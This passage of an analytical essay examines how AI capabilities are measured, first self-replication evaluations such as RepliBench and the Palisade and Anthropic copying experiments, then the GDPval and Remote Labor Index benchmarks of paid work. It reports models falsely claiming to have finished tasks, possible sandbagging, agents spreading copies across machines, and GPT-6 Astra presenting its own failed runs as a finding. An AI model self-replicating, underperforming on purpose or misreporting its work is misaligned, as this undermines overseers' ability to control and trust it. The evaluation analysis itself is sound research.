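Testing the components separately also gives earlier warning. Suppose replication takes four independent steps and an agent's chance of completing each one doubles from 20% to 40%. Its chance of completing all four rises from 0.2% to 2.6%. If a tester gave the agent ten attempts at the full task before the improvement and ten after, it would most likely fail them all, but the component scores would show the improvement immediately.

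AISI's latest published results, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, use 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five top models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to replicate onto the new machines and persist there, which was the same pattern as in the spring. The 60% can't be compared with the earlier "15 of 20" because it is a success rate on a different selection of evaluations, not a count of families.

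### From four components to the whole

It is tempting to multiply the component scores together. If an agent passes each of four components 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all four in 0.8⁴ of its runs, or 41%. Without independence, the answer can be very different. Imagine 100 runs in which each component fails 20 times:

| How the failures fall | Runs that pass all four components |
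|---|---|
| All in the same 20 runs | 80 |
| Independently of one another | 41 |
| Never two in the same run | 20 |

Failures will tend to coincide if they have a common cause, such as an agent that loses track of its instructions. They could also avoid one another. An agent with a fixed budget may run out late in the task precisely because it was so careful at the start. In general, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of passing component *i*,

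$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The lower limit falls quickly as components are added, reaching zero with five components at 80%. To guarantee a 50% chance on the whole task, an agent would need 87.5% on each of four components, or 97.5% on each of 20. Separate tests can't show where the agent's chance lies between the limits, since no single run includes all the components.

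Even these limits hold only if the agent is as likely to pass a component in a full run as in the separate test, where the testers have prepared a clean starting point. In a full run, the agent starts each step from whatever it left behind in the last one. Suppose it passes the first component 80% of the time but each later one only 60% of the time, because it inherits its own half-finished work. It then completes all four in 17% of runs, which is below the supposed minimum of 20%. If instead it notices every failure and gets one independent second try at each component, its chance of passing each one rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing all four is 85%, above the supposed maximum.

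### What happens between the components

Whoever writes a component task has already chosen the agent's next step. In a real attempt, the agent must choose each step itself, notice when one has gone wrong, and keep working for hours or days without losing track of the task.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that this matters a great deal. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents rerun the experiments in machine learning papers after the testers have deleted some of the code. Performance drops sharply as the testers delete more code and leave more of the work to the agent. Decisions made along the way, such as how to debug a failure, were critical. In cybersecurity, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports that three models completed a fixed chain of nine tasks, but that results became erratic when agents planned their own steps.

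Some RepliBench tasks do involve a sequence of actions. In one, the agent must create a copy of itself that can then do the same task on the next machine. But AISI points out that the tasks are simplified versions of real-world actions, and that an AI system in the real world would have to complete several of these actions in a row without being detected.

### Evidence of inability and evidence of ability

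AISI claims only that models that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, and that success on every task wouldn't guarantee that they can. I think this modest claim is correct in form. The inequality shows why failure is much stronger evidence than success. If a model has a 2% chance of completing one necessary component, its chance of replicating is at most 2%, however well it does on the others. High scores on every component give only a weak lower bound on that chance, and often none.

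The cap depends on two conditions. The first is that the testers saw the agent's best performance. An unsuitable harness, a small budget or the agent's reluctance can hide an ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. A refusal scores zero, the same as a failure caused by inability. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be worse because it is harder to spot. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts with an automatic monitor and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though it acknowledges the monitor could have missed some cases.

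The other condition is that the agent cannot work around the component it fails. I expect arguments from inability to fail on this condition first.

All the models failed AISI's identity checks, and this failure would keep them from using ordinary banks. But a human accomplice could pass the checks for them, and a system that runs on other people's machines doesn't need a bank account. A model also doesn't have to extract its weights if anyone can download them. AISI therefore limits its claim to "the model we are considering" of how replication would happen.

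### What safety decisions have relied on

Developers have justified releasing models by treating failure on autonomy tests as evidence of inability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 0% in 100 trials of autonomous replication tasks, although it completed some of the substeps. The company rated autonomy as low risk and released the model.

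If the 100 trials were independent and equally hard, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The larger uncertainty was whether OpenAI had elicited the model's best performance. A LessWrong post, also titled *GPT-4o system card*, said it was unclear whether much more powerful prompting or scaffolding was possible.

METR took more care over this in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It based its argument on the model's time horizon, which it put at 2 hours 42 minutes, and looked for reasons that figure could be far too low. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw little benefit beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own harness seemed to do worse than METR's. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR didn't verify OpenAI's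 assurance that it hadn't suppressed relevant capabilities.

METR then projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and most of its projections stayed below 20 hours. It judged the worst-case horizon too short for replication against active opposition, especially since agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and called the threat "very unlikely" over those six months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have since finished tasks that take a person about a working week, so the same argument wouldn't apply to them.

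OpenAI has also changed which risks it rates. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three tracked categories under the second version of its safety framework, so autonomous replication is not a tracked category.

### End-to-end tests

Researchers have begun to test whole sequences, though they disagree about what a whole sequence includes. In tests at Fudan University, two fairly weak models made a running copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The tests counted this as success, but it corresponds to only one of AISI's four groups.

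Palisade Research set a harder test in May 2026, in which agents had to break into a machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The underlying skills may have improved more slowly. If the task were a chain of four independent, equally hard steps, success on each step would only have to rise from 49% to 95% for overall success to rise from 6% to 81%. The machines were vulnerable by design, and the researchers told the agents to replicate. Security experts doubted that an agent could move files as large as a model's across a monitored network unnoticed.

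Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on whether models that can do the individual steps of self-replication can also combine them. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when putting them together. One with 9 billion parameters, for instance, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. On a simulated network of eight machines, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested to complete the full replication cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

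The experiment also shows why independence is a poor assumption. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Multiplying the first generation's success rate would have badly underestimated success in later generations.

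Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had engineered the test to succeed by launching the agents, telling them to spread and leaving the target machines without a login. The missing login matters because it removes a step that a real attempt would need. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound for this reason, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. The objection to the instruction to spread is weaker, because researchers have to tell the agent to try when they are testing its ability. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the agent had no reason to try.

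Palisade's and Anthropic's tests show that some agents can connect several steps, but they leave out earning money, passing identity checks and evading defenders for long periods. RepliBench covers more of the component skills but doesn't test whether agents can connect them. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) combines the two approaches by scoring milestones within a single realistic run. The agent gets an ordinary goal, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and the testers record whether it analyses the goal, decides to replicate, creates a working copy and checks that the copy solved the problem. These scores estimate how likely the agent is to complete each step given its own earlier steps, which separate component tests can't do. But because the agent decides for itself whether to replicate, a run that stops at the second milestone may reflect a lack of inclination rather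 than ability.

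## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two tests of paid work

Paid work is easier to test than autonomous replication, which nobody can safely ask an agent to attempt in full. A tester can ask for the finished product and have someone in the trade judge it. Two benchmarks from October 2025 do this, and their first results seem to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

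### Where the work comes from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, any files it requires, and the professional's own finished version. Reviewers checked that someone else in the occupation could do the task from the information supplied. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

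The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Another professional in the same occupation compares the human's work and the agent's without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders could sometimes guess which work was the agent's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agree about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them calls a tie.

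For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They paid an average of $41 for each project's brief, input files and finished product. The 240 projects they kept include game development, architecture, product design and video. Completing a project took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost about $633 on average.

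Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the agent's work passes. It passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often. The evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, which is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but they could miss a subtle fault in a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

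### Results in 2025 and 2026

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two tests for Epoch AI in February 2026, when both had new top scores.

| | GDPval, wins and ties | RLI, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best agent in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The rise on the RLI, from six projects to about ten, could easily be luck. Both February scores also come from models that are now several generations old. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* lists a higher top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, but GDPval scores from different testers aren't always comparable. Artificial Analysis, for instance, has an AI judge compare models with one another, so its results don't show how often a model matches a person.

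The gap between the two tests appears even with the same model. In each test's launch results, GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the RLI's projects.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the disagreement to the content and context of the tasks. The disagreement has at least five possible causes, and some matter more than others.

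The RLI's projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and GDPval's own results show that models win less often on longer tasks. But this difference in length would account for only part of the drop from 74% to 4%. It would lower a score of 74% to about 46% with the slope typical of METR's suite, and only to about 71% with the much flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found for written office tasks.

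APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's comparison, is also evidence against task length as the main cause. Its tasks, drawn from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take people only two hours on average, yet the best score in February was 30%. Its makers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the time people take is a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for models.

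**Occupations and file types** are probably the largest cause. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and agents usually hand in text or Microsoft Office files. The RLI has more design, animation and audio, because Mazeika and colleagues needed products that an evaluator could inspect in a web browser. That requirement led them to leave out back-end programming, although coding is one of the things agents do best. The RLI projects that agents completed successfully were often reports, interactive charts, logos or sound effects. Scores on GDPval also varied by file type.

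Neither benchmark uses a representative sample of paid work. GDPval's 220 public tasks include five from each occupation, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one, even though the benchmark is named after GDP. The RLI's automation rate counts a cheap logo as much as an expensive building design. Weighted by price, Manus's automation rate falls from 2.5% to 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

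*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills, the broadest coverage of the benchmarks it compares. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing domains by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their rival benchmark covers areas such as chip design and biology and omits government and real estate. That choice makes sense for tracking what the most expensive models are good for, but estimating how much of the economy AI could affect requires covering more ordinary occupations as well.

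Some agents tested on RLI used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so they had to use weaker substitutes. Others had to pass video work to a separate model, Veo 3, which has trouble with text. At launch, agents also had a limit of one hour per project. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects with a command line and 0.8% with a desktop. Better tools might still raise scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software.

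**Context.** Both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs at the start and allow no questions, so context can't explain much of the gap between their scores. Context is more likely to explain a gap between performance on these benchmarks and performance in real work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

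A preference test and an acceptance test can disagree. A grader may prefer the human's report to an AI report that any manager would have accepted, or may have to choose between two unusable reports. Patwardhan and colleagues had new graders review the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's. The graders rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They rated nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in the remaining 23% of ratings they preferred GPT-5's version.

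GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most 18% of all its work was unfit. If everything that won or tied was usable, GPT-5 would have scored at least 82% on GDPval under a simple test of acceptability. The RLI's rule is stricter because the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, which in practice is close to counting wins and ties. GPT-5's score on GDPval's tasks would therefore probably not fall to a few per cent under the RLI's rule.

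### One task from each

In one GDPval task that Brand and Burnham summarise, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. It has to prepare a quote for a possible client as an Excel file, using the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. The quote must also meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the agent has to find on the web.

The score shows whether a professional likes the agent's quote at least as much as a colleague's. An agent that misread one of the standards could still win if the colleague's quote was worse, but a client who needed equipment that met that standard would reject the agent's quote. Account managers also have to find out what the client wants and perhaps negotiate the price. The GDPval task supplies the client's requirements and involves no negotiation. The construct is therefore closer to "preparing a quote from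 complete information" than to "managing an account".

In one of the RLI's public projects, the agent gets photographs of a set of earbuds from different angles and has to produce a 3D model of them and five animations of their features. The freelancer who did the job reported spending 60 hours on it. All six pieces have to be good enough and show the same earbuds, so a client could reject the whole set because of one bad animation.

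An agent that planned the animations very well but rendered them badly would fail. If the project had asked only for a written plan of the five animations, it would have resembled a GDPval task, and the same agent might have beaten the freelancer. Both versions are economically valuable work, but only the original tests whether an agent can make a product video rather than just plan one.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

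Epoch AI's staff have tried a more direct approach by giving agents work from the staff's own jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job* (Epoch AI) describes the first trial, in which Ho picked tasks from his own work and the agents failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger version from October 2026, the Epoch Automation Reports.

Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research articles, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would and had its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff.

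Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The same work therefore scores 65% with partial credit and zero if only finished work counts. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, since the unmet requirements may include the hardest ones.

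The models failed mostly through poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a staff designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

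In November, Hong found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for an employee.

This is better evidence about delegation than a blind preference, because the graders knew what the work was for and would have had to use it. But it comes from one small research organisation, whose work includes a lot of experimental design, which agents are bad at. A firm that mostly writes routine reports might get different results.

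The score also has an unusual downward bias. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the average can stay below 100% indefinitely, even as staff hand over more and more of their work to it.

### What the scores should predict

To have predictive validity, a test of paid work should forecast outcomes such as which tasks employers give to agents, how much time workers save or how much money agents earn. A rise in both scores and AI use over the years doesn't establish this, because almost every measure of AI has risen in that time.

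A comparison between occupations would be more convincing. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, and did much worse in some other sectors. If these differences carry over to real work, workers in the first three sectors should later hand more tasks to AI and save more time than workers elsewhere with similar pay and equally digital jobs. With only five public tasks per occupation, however, the scores are noisy, so a study could miss a real relationship.

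Better still, an employer could give a model to randomly chosen workers and measure how long everyone takes and how good the results are. The employer could then check whether the model saves the most time on the kinds of task where the benchmark predicted success. If the workers with the model saved no time, that would count against the benchmark only if they had really used it.

OpenAI has estimated time savings from GDPval, but by calculation. Suppose a professional asks a model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for review, *H* the professional's own time and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

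$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

On average, professionals took 404 minutes to do a task (*H*) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (*R*). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so trying it first and redoing the task when it lost would take an expected 360 minutes, about 44 minutes less than doing the task without it.

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review or repair | Speed with both |
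|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o would have slowed professionals down, even though it produced its work 327 times as fast as they did. With these figures, a model needs a win rate above about 28% to save any time. At GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60%, the professional would be about 1.5 times as fast, if the other times stayed the same.

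The calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, which is optimistic when two experts agree only 71% of the time. It also leaves out the harm done by mistakes that get through. Catastrophic work made up at most 2% of GPT-5's output, but if reviewers missed all of it and each mistake did harm equivalent to about 40 hours' work, the whole saving would disappear. The calculation can also understate the saving, because a professional can often repair a flawed draft faster than starting again. Finding out how these errors balance would require measuring people at work.

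The RLI's "dollars earned" figure is hypothetical too. Manus was credited with $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, but these amounts add up the prices of the freelancers' original work, and no client paid the agent.

Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI partly automated the making of basic charts in its daily work after Fable 5.1 passed the acceptance test for that step. This is evidence from real use, but it covers a single task at the organisation that wrote the test. Hong and colleagues also suggest that AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest.

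### A job and its tasks

Even a perfect score on either benchmark would leave much of a job untested. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversation with other people. The RLI excludes projects that need contact with the client or a team. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent could complete all 240 projects and still be worse than people at the excluded work. A critic can add that a job also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing and answering for the results.

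One reply is that AI can change a job without replacing all of it. Hong and colleagues handed their charts over to AI, and they expect people to hand over other tasks one by one as AI reaches the required quality. An employer can then regroup the remaining tasks so that fewer people do them or the same people produce more. Brand and Burnham similarly think high scores would mean that other professions become more like programming is today, with less time spent carrying out tasks and more spent planning, delegating and checking.

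On this view, a single task is the right thing to test only if separating it from the rest of the job takes little work. For GDPval, experienced professionals chose the tasks, gathered the files and wrote down everything a stranger would need to know. The model's time doesn't include those hours. If an employee needs three hours to prepare a four-hour task for an agent, success on the benchmark is worth little to the employer.

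The tasks that people keep also limit the gain from the ones they hand over. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works this out for AI research. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let σ measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Even with unlimited AI labour, a fixed group of researchers can multiply its output by at most

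$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If AI does half of the tasks and σ is close to 0, output can at most double, because the researchers can only put twice as much effort into the other half. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about six times the original output. Applying that limit to accountants or designers would require estimating σ for their work, but the same reasoning holds for any job whose tasks depend on one another.

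OpenAI's figures imply that even if a model won every comparison on GDPval, a professional who still spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work would be only about 3.6 times as fast as before. A larger speedup would require quicker reviews, or enough trust in the model to skip some of them.
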